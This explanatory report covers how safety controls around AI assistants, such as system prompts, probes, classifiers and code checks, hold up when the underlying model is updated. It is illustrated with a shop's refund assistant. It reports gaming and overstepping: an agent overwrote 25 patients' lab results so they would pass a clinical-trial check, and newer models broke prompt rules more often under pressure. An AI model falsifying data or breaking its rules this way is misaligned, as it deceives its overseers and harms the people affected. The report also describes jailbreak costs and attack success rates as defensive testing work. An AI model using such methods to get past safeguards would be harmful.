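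The bound also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. The 15,000 failed attempts by Deep and colleagues don't limit how often an attack over a long conversation would succeed, or how often the model would paraphrase a secret, because the test covered neither. Another 15,000 failed attempts of the same kind would halve the bound to 0.01%, but both cases would remain untested.

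### Time and money as measures of resistance

Some evaluators measure how much work it takes to get through a system's safeguards, since any determined attacker may eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but needed a new method for the later one.

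The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The 40-fold increase therefore means that the attack took longer to develop, but the attacker still lost little accuracy.

The comparison covers two unnamed systems and one of the most heavily defended topics. In the institute's other tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. It also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because a model can answer a forbidden question incorrectly or in terms that a novice can't use.

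The time experts need to get past safeguards also depends on their tools. The UK AI Security Institute's automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks could shorten that time even if a system's safeguards haven't changed. The institute has tested newer models since the report, but its blog listed no second edition of the report among posts up to late October 2026.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak methods, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak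 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit because the search found nothing. Like a set of trials in which no attack succeeded, it applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI ran. The estimates also assume that the attacker puts in little effort beyond running the toolkit. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

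FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol can be consistent with OpenAI's figure of 59% refusals on its cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI presents that figure as a measure of the model's trained refusals, whereas FAR.AI tested the model with its other safeguards in place. FAR.AI also counted only methods that worked on most requests, so a model could answer many individual requests without any one method being counted.

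Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources and don't measure effort, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors isn't secure in the sense that good encryption is. That is a sensible standard for a developer who claims that a defence solves the problem, but an operator deciding whether a control is worth installing also needs to know what an attacker would spend and what they could gain. Spending $14,000 to obtain one $240 refund makes no sense, but if the method keeps working, the attacker recovers the money by the 59th refund, or sooner if they also sell the method.

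## What happens to these controls when the underlying model changes?

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. Suppose the shop has tested its assistant thoroughly, and the provider then retires the model behind it. The shop switches to the successor without changing its prompt or code. How much of the old result still holds depends on what each control relies on the model to do.

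- The system prompt works only through the model that reads it. The new model interprets the same sentence with different weights, so it may be stricter or looser about what counts as staff approval.
- A probe reads the main model's internal activity. New weights turn the same message into different numbers, so the provider has to rebuild the probe.
- A separate classifier has its own weights and gives the same verdict on the same text. But the new model writes different text, some of which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training examples.
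- The refund function still compares an amount with $100. It keeps working unless the new model uses its tools differently, for example by issuing store credit where the old one would have requested a refund.

### The same prompt, read by a different model

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how model updates affect how often models meet ordinary requirements. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the rest, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without an instruction. They ran the prompts on three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and compared versions within each family.

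The newer version met a requirement less often than the older one in 22.9% of cases, and about as often or more often in the rest. When the prompt didn't state a requirement, accuracy dropped by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Even the update from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim.

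Unstated requirements are a problem because an operator may not know it relies on them. Developers usually add an instruction after they see something go wrong, so they don't write down what the old model did well by default. For example, the shop's assistant might always have told customers to keep the packaging, although nobody had asked it to. In 41.1% of cases, the models in the study met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which gives a developer little reason to spell it out. Writing down every requirement isn't a good solution, since accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer.

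The shop's prompt states the $100 limit, which makes it safer than an unstated requirement, but compliance with stated requirements also got worse. The study included no attackers and mostly measured answer quality. It shows that an ordinary model update can change a prompt's effect, but not how often an update would allow an unapproved refund.

An operator may also switch to a different company's model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, swapped between three open models while keeping all the text around the model fixed. That text contained workplace rules, a description of the assistant as someone who doesn't bend them, and invented memories of refusing to cut corners. In each of 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields, the assistant chose between several options and the user pushed back on its choice. Each model ran every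 scenario five times, and a separate model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

Gemma 4 31B complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%.

| Models swapped | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

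Kang and colleagues conclude that compliance drifted in both swaps involving Gemma, but not between GLM and DeepSeek. The evidence for drift between Gemma and DeepSeek is thin, because the interval almost includes zero and the researchers didn't correct for testing several pairs. The result for GLM and DeepSeek doesn't rule out regressions, which are cases that a system handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it. Two models can each break the rules in about 6% of runs but in different scenarios, so a swap can fix some failures and introduce as many new ones without changing the average.

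Before each scenario, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A judge rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules, even in runs where the model later broke them. The shop would therefore learn nothing by asking a new model whether it will respect the refund limit.

Removing the description and memories, while leaving the workplace rules in place, lowered Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no significant difference to GLM's or DeepSeek's. Kang and colleagues also tried adding a note telling the model that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, but this didn't significantly help any of the three. The scenarios were multiple-choice and came from one benchmark, so these effects may differ in size for an assistant that writes freely and uses tools.

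### Probes that stay behind

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and then changed the models in 12 ways. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

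Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused one in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models fell below an AUC of 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Across all cases, probes that looked for personal information had big drops 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

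Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, but in a form that the old probes couldn't detect.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between fine-tuning and quantization. Fine-tuning one 7-billion-parameter model on 256 examples about refusals lowered standard probes' performance by 8.1 points. Probes that describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average when the same model was updated. These probes are easier to carry over because similarities between texts can persist when the numbers representing those texts change.

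AUC takes no account of the blocking threshold, which matters in use. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A threshold T flags this share of them:

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. To flag 1%, the developer sets T at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update then raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe flags 9.2% of harmless messages. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the probe flags only 0.04% of them, and it also misses more harmful ones. The AUC doesn't change in either case, because every message keeps its place in the ranking.

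Shifts like these occur in real models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept them unchanged while replacing the model with its next release or training stage. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when Mistral 7B's base model was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions.

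The single fall is more worrying for safety. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A provider that checked only AUC would have approved the probe even though its detection rate had fallen by about half. Duan's criteria would not have marked any of the 18 probes as out of date.

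Most of the trouble arose in comparisons that started from a base model, one not trained as an assistant. Nine of those ten crossed one of the two lines, compared with two of the eight that started from a model already trained to follow instructions. An operator's updates usually start from the second kind of model. However, the comparisons also differed in their data and prompt formatting, so the contrast doesn't prove that routine updates cause less trouble. Shire and Kim built the probes themselves on small public models, and they make no claim about any company's deployed system. For a provider that uses probes, as Anthropic does, the result means that a new model needs a new threshold as well as a new probe.

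### Text classifiers and code

A classifier that reads text doesn't depend on the main model's internal numbers, which, as Duan notes, makes it easier to reuse with another model. But it may miss things when the new model words its replies differently. For example, the old assistant might have written "I have refunded $240", while the new one writes "All sorted, you'll see it on your statement." A classifier trained on the old assistant's replies could catch the first and miss the second.

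The evidence on how model updates affect these controls is indirect. Guard models did much worse on unfamiliar prompts in Young's tests, and they sometimes changed their verdicts when She and colleagues added harmless documents to the input. Both studies changed the text given to the guard models, not the model that wrote it. They show that guard models are sensitive to new material, but not how much new material an update brings.

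Code isn't sensitive to style, but it depends on the data it reads. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. A script checked each patient's lab result against a limit and found that only 30 of 55 qualified. The agent, running on MiniMax-M2.7, overwrote the other 25 patients' results so that they would pass.

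The script would have compared the numbers correctly before and after the change, but the agent had permission to edit them. That permission does no harm until a model uses it, so an operator could run the same check for months with one model and discover the weakness only after switching to another. In the shop, the equivalent would be an assistant that could edit the staff approval records. A test that counts only the unapproved refunds the old model obtained would miss this, since that model might never have tried to edit a record.

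### Newer versions are not steadily harder to attack

Several comparisons between model versions give little evidence that each new model resists attacks better than the last. Operators therefore have little reason to expect a new model to make up for any weakening of the controls around it.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested three of Anthropic's models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. It used two kinds of automated attack on each model, one adaptive and one limited to a single attempt, and the same five judges throughout.

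| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both kinds | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive attacks, counting only those with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single attempts, counting only those with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

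Fable 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, did worse than both. However, AI4I tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, when the open model that had written the attacks was no longer the strongest available. AI4I replaced it with a newer one and also changed the model that guided the adaptive attacks, so the 8.19% for Fable 5.1 reflects changes in the attacking models as well as the target.

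AI4I argues that a better attacker can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised success rates in every category. Under adaptive attack, the rate for requests involving child safety instead fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. The jump from 0.42% to 7.63% for single attempts is also large for a change between two attackers of similar size from the same family. Testing the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done so, and AI4I is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is also less certain, because Opus 4.8 did worse when only one or two judges, instead of four, had to agree that an attack succeeded.

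Even with a perfect rerun, an outsider couldn't tell what had changed at Anthropic. Fable 5 returned nothing in about 44% of attempts. The model may have declined to answer, or a filter outside its weights may have blocked the reply. AI4I couldn't tell which, because it used a hosted service and saw only the returned text. If Anthropic had loosened a filter without changing the weights, attack success could have risen in the same way.

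Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 on adaptive attacks came from not replying. Among the attacks that received a reply, success rates against the two models were almost equal. That comparison is also imperfect, because the models replied to different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 didn't reply to the most obviously harmful requests, the ones it did answer would be harder to judge.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma. The attack success rates were 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra ran these open models on rented hardware, without a provider's hidden filters, so changes in a provider's safeguards can't explain the differences.

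The differences between Gemma generations could still be partly due to chance. Mitra ran the search three times per model. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 every time, but with so few runs the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Mitra therefore claims no statistical significance and has withdrawn the lower p-values in the paper's first version. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so generation and size changed together. A small language model judged the responses, and when a larger one checked a sample of those judged harmful, it agreed on only 74%.

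When Mitra replayed attacks developed against the other generations, Gemma 3 produced harmful responses only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. An operator who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and retested with the old attacks would have seen a low rate of harmful responses, even though Gemma 3 was the weakest of the four models.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models that accept both images and text, along with each model's successor. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and the researchers sent the same prompts to every model. People rated how harmful the responses were.

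| Model and successor | Attack success rate, older | Attack success rate, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may explain part of the rise. Ford and colleagues can't say whether training or a moderation layer was responsible, because they used the models through the providers' interfaces, which don't show either. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and the statistical model used to adjust for differences between raters didn't fully converge.

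The paper's figures for the older models also conflict. Its appendix gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 30% on text-only prompts, but the main text gives 4.3%. GPT-5's rate on those prompts was 26%, which is slightly lower than the appendix figure but about six times the main-text figure. GPT's overall rate rose under either figure, but the size of the rise depends on which is correct.

Li and colleagues tested agents on work tasks, without attacking them. In each of their 40 scenarios, the system prompt set ethical, legal or safety rules and the user's request set a performance target that was hard to reach honestly. They compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. Five of the newer models broke the rules less often, and four broke them more often.

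Only two of these changes were too large for the choice of scenarios to explain. The violation rate rose from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. Gemini Pro's fall from 55.6% to 43.8% was within the margin of error. The five-to-four split is therefore weak evidence of a general pattern, but the two clear rises show that an upgrade can make rule-breaking more common. Language models judged all the runs, and no human checked their judgments.

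### What the comparisons imply for controls

Mitra's results concern the models' weights, while those from AI4I and from Ford and colleagues concern whatever mixture of weights and filters the provider was serving. None of these studies kept a separate classifier or code-enforced rule fixed while replacing the model behind it, so they don't show that any such control failed after an update.

Li and colleagues and Kang and colleagues come closer to answering this question for one kind of control, rules written in the prompt. Compliance with the same rules changed with the model, which is direct evidence that a system prompt tested on one model can't be assumed to work as well on the next.

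For classifiers, the effect is on how much harmful material reaches them. Let m be the share of attacks in which the main model produces forbidden content, and c the share of that content that the classifier misses. The share that gets through the whole system is

S = m × c

Suppose an operator's classifier misses 10% of harmful replies. With AI4I's rates for m, harmful content would get through in 0.27% of attacks on Fable 5 and 0.82% of attacks on Fable 5.1. Attacks would succeed three times as often, even though the classifier was as good as before. In practice, c could also rise or fall, because the new model's harmful replies may be harder or easier to recognise.

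The same calculation gives a different result for a code-enforced rule that covers every route to the shop's money. A new model might request three times as many unapproved $240 refunds, but the function would hold all of them. Staff would have more requests to review, and a customer would have more chances to deceive a staff member.

### When the text around the model changes

Sometimes the wrapper changes while the model stays the same. xAI edited Grok's wrapper several times in 2025, and its explanations show how easily such an edit can go wrong.

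In February, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI publishes, had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Babuschkin said that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk had no part in it, and that "the system is working as it should". Publishing the prompt allowed outsiders to catch the change, but xAI's own checks had not kept the line out of the public version, and the correction depended on someone happening to look.

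The failure in July was more serious. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that Grok posted extremist and antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update late on 7 July that put outdated instructions back into Grok's input. These led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

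xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by Wccftech. If this is right, testing the weights alone on 8 July would have found nothing new. The trigger was in the wrapper, but the model still wrote the posts, and another model might have reacted to the same instructions more mildly or ignored them. Operators therefore need to test the prompt and the model together whenever either changes.

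Later that month, xAI edited Grok 4's system prompt to stop the model from looking up Musk's opinions before it answered questions on sensitive subjects, and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). The edit is a sensible stopgap, but when the corrected model arrives, the prompt will contain an instruction written for weights that are no longer in use, and someone will have to remember to remove or retest it. The instructions that returned on 7 July were also left over from an earlier version of the system.

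## How can an operator test a control again after an update?

The shop has a deadline for retesting its refund assistant, because providers stop running the models they retire. Anthropic and OpenAI announce retirements in advance, though other changes arrive without notice. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, but it may retire a preview model with two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

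### What pinning a version fixes

An operator pins a model by naming an exact version in every request, so the provider can't substitute a newer one. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change and that any updated version gets a new ID. This guarantee doesn't cover the short aliases that Anthropic accepts for some older models. An alias points to the model's latest snapshot, so Anthropic can move an operator to new weights without any change in the operator's code.

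Pinning lets the shop choose when to switch, within the notice period, and keeps the old version available for comparison. But the provider's software around the model can still change. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each token can all change under a fixed model ID. A shop that relies on the provider's classifiers therefore can't pin them.

Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, but some have been larger. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Pinning the model would not have prevented the error.

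A pinned model also keeps its weaknesses, so attackers who find a method that works on it can keep using that method until the operator switches models or adds another control.

### Three procedures for switching models

The published procedures mainly test quality, not resistance to attack, but the shop can adapt them.

The method in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) starts with a "production contract", a list of required behaviours with a measurable threshold for each. The shop's contract might allow no unapproved refunds above $100 and require the assistant to state the returns policy correctly 95% of the time. The operator groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each prompt several times, and records the model, the prompt version and the time. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's score with its own threshold, so a friendlier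 tone can't make up for extra refunds. If any group falls short, the operator holds the update, changes the prompt or the workflow, or uses a fallback, and then tests again.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models by manually running 25 coding prompts three to five times each. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks that required structured output broke more often. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspect a silent update but acknowledge that operators often can't tell one from ordinary randomness.

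They also admit choosing their thresholds by intuition, and three to five runs of each prompt are too few to support a strict threshold.

An operator can test the gate itself by breaking the system on purpose. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety constraints from the prompt of a system that handles support tickets. The policy pass rate fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked the release both times. A version with a subtler fault, which lowered the rate by 8 and 2 points, also failed the gate.

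Verint, which sells customer-service software, has to replace models about every 12 months. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month:

1. Select models that meet the company's requirements on risk, licensing and cost.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required output format.
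3. Compare each model with the old one on correct answers and on how often it says it doesn't know.
4. Drop any that are less correct, noticeably slower or much more likely to say they don't know.
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the prompt if necessary, and test again.
6. Choose among the remaining models by region, price and quality.

The company sets the tolerance, using the old model as its standard. A language model judged correctness, and three people graded a sample of answers to measure the judge's mistakes. On Verint's own questions, the judge approved t = 90.5% of correct answers, but also f = 37.5% of incorrect ones. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the chance that an approved answer is right is

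t / (t + f) = 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 71%

Casey and colleagues included this uncertainty in a 90% interval for the difference between each candidate model and the old one. Of the 11 candidates, two failed on output format, and three more dropped out because their intervals included a decline in correctness. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, answered an estimated 9.8 percentage points more of Verint's questions correctly than the old model did (interval 4.2 to 16.2).

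This puts the burden of proof on the new model, which is appropriate for a safety control. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its gate decides whether to promote, hold or roll back each release, and the main reason for rejecting a release was too little test evidence.

Verint's procedure needs two changes before the shop can use it for refunds. It penalises a model for declining too often, but the shop also needs to know whether a model declines too rarely. Qwen3-32B gave "I don't know" answers 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the old model. A lower rate is welcome in a question-answering service, but a model that declines less often could also grant more improper refunds. The procedure also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model, which Chouldechova and colleagues showed can be false. The shop could avoid that problem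 by using payment records instead of a judge.

Tursio makes a search product that turns questions about a company's data into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product's prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less of what the prompts left unsaid. The team drew 110 test questions from customers' past use and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. Tursio chose to tolerate no failures, so for each new model, developers run the questions, rewrite the prompts behind any failures, and repeat until every question passes. They then run the older regression tests, and if any fail, they add questions and rewrite the prompts again.

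The rewritten prompts passed 100% of the tests on GPT-4.1. But the developers had revised the prompts in response to failed tests, so the score is weak evidence of how the prompts would perform on questions the developers hadn't seen. Testing the final prompts on questions held back during revision would give a better estimate.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, about as long as Anthropic's minimum notice, and the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. Verint's old prompt, by contrast, worked well on the new models, and none of the rewrites that Casey and colleagues tested was clearly better. An operator should therefore test the existing prompt before writing a new one.

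### Comparing two versions case by case

Two versions can have the same pass rate and still fail on different requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on how deployed systems should divide work between models, checks and people, propose a statistic for behavioural drift:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the old and new versions choose different types of outcome for the same request.

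Drift doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. It also doesn't count changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions answer a question about returns and only the new answer is wrong, D stays at zero. Drift doesn't measure severity either, so needlessly holding a $20 refund counts as much as wrongly paying $240.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 saved refund requests through both versions. Each request has one right outcome, either paying or holding for staff.

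| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 976 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 4 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the old version fails 10 and the new one fails 18. The update fixed 6 failures and introduced 14 new ones, so drift, the share of cases whose result changed, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

To judge whether the new version is worse overall, the shop can use an exact paired test, which ignores the 980 cases where the versions agree. If the update made the assistant neither better nor worse, each of the 20 changed cases would be equally likely to be a repair or a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

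p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version that looks only for worsening, which gives about 0.06. Both figures are above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the test doesn't establish that the new version is worse overall.

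The result also doesn't establish that the new version is as good. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a drop of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Verint's team would reject the update under its own standard of proof. The 0.05 limit is also a fragile basis for the decision, because a split of 15 to 5 would have given p ≈ 0.04.

Whatever the p-value, someone at the shop should inspect all 14 new failures. A single wrong payment may reveal a method that any customer could repeat. The failures may also have something in common. If all 14 involved customers who falsely claimed staff approval, and none of the repairs did, the paired test on that category alone would give p ≈ 0.0001. The shop must choose the categories before seeing the results, since almost any group of failures will share some feature. Some medical-device makers similarly agree with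 the regulator on a plan for future changes.

Some of the 14 may be random. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong. Changes in hardware or serving software that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. Rounding errors can cause such flips even when the model always picks its most likely next token. A 2% drift could therefore appear without any update. Operators can't always turn off deliberate randomness because Anthropic's latest interface no longer accepts the "temperature" setting that controls it.

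The shop can measure this background drift by running the old version twice. It can then repeat each of the 14 cases, perhaps 20 times on each version, to find those that fail more often after the update. Even occasional failures of a control matter, because a customer can keep trying.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing cases that are unlikely to flip, which let them shorten one benchmark by almost half. This saves money when a team tests many small changes. But the shop should keep its most serious cases even if no version has failed them, because a first failure on one of those could be the most important result of the test.

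### New attacks for the new version

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression suite of core tasks and past failures. The operator reruns it after any change to the model, its prompts or the way the system ranks documents, and after any major update to the documents. The suite can show that an old fault has returned or that the model refuses less firmly.

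But a frozen test suite can't search for weaknesses that only the new model has, which is why Mitra's replayed attacks made Gemma 3 look safer than it was. Abbas and colleagues call for testing each update with requests that differ from the old ones. If people try to defeat the control, the shop also needs to test it with attackers who can adapt to the new version.

An adaptive attacker sends different messages to each version, so the shop can't compare the results case by case. It can instead assign comparable testers to each version, give them the same tools and number of attempts, and compare how many succeed. It has to run this test while the old model is still available. Otherwise, like AI4I, it may be unable to tell a better attacker from a weaker model.

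What the testers should do depends on the control:

- For a rule in the system prompt, they try to talk the new model out of it.
- For a classifier, they get the new model to produce forbidden replies and count how many the classifier misses. They also check how many of its ordinary replies the classifier blocks.
- For the refund function, ordinary software tests can check the arithmetic. The testers then look at what the new model does after the function holds a payment, in case it tries store credit or several smaller refunds.

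The operator should add successful attacks to its regression suite and withhold some of them from the people who revise the prompt. It should also store its tests and results outside the provider's systems, because a provider can shut down its testing tools. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its testing tool, Evals.

### Monitoring and rollback

Even a provider's own tests can miss a serious change. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released updates to small groups first, but these checks didn't catch the problems users reported in August 2025. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

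Something similar happened in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed. Each change affected different users at different times. One was a system-prompt instruction to make responses shorter, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed four days later because it hurt coding quality. Anthropic said that its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

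In both cases, user complaints helped expose the fault. The shop can't rely on complaints, because a customer who receives an undeserved $240 has no reason to report it. Instead, it has to compare payments with staff approvals and watch for changes in held payments, repeated requests and refunds per 1,000 chats. Recording the model and prompt version with every chat helps the shop trace such a change to an update.

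The shop could also run 200 saved requests every day to detect unannounced updates. If a fault affected each request independently with a probability of 0.8%, the share of requests that Anthropic's routing error initially affected, the daily test would miss it about 20% of the time. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the exchange tended to go there too. The shop's test account might therefore receive only good replies while some customers received one bad reply after another. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends also monitoring the live application and adding new cases from it to the test set.

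The shop can limit the damage from anything the tests missed by sending only a small share of customers to the new version at first. If something goes wrong, it should restore the old model, prompt, classifier and wrapper together, because restoring only the prompt would create an untested combination. This works only while the old model is still running, so the 60 days have to cover the tests, the gradual switch and some time to watch the results.

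After that, or if the fault is in the provider's own software, the shop needs a fallback it has already tested. This could be another company's model, or the same assistant without the refund tool, with staff handling every payment. Rolling back can't recover refunds already paid, so the shop may want to delay payouts by a day during the first weeks of a new version.

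## When does one bypass show that a control has failed? The dispute over Claude Fable 5

If one customer gets an unapproved $240 refund through the shop's payment function, the function has failed, because it is meant to stop every unapproved payment. A single bypass of a classifier is harder to interpret, because its developers expect some mistakes. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about what one such bypass meant, and users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days.

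### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards and gave it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for general use, so controls outside the weights had to keep the public from using the hacking ability it shared with Mythos 5. In a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

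Like Anthropic's latest defences against weapons questions, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards combine a probe with a separate classifier. If they block a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have switched on this fallback.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

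| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
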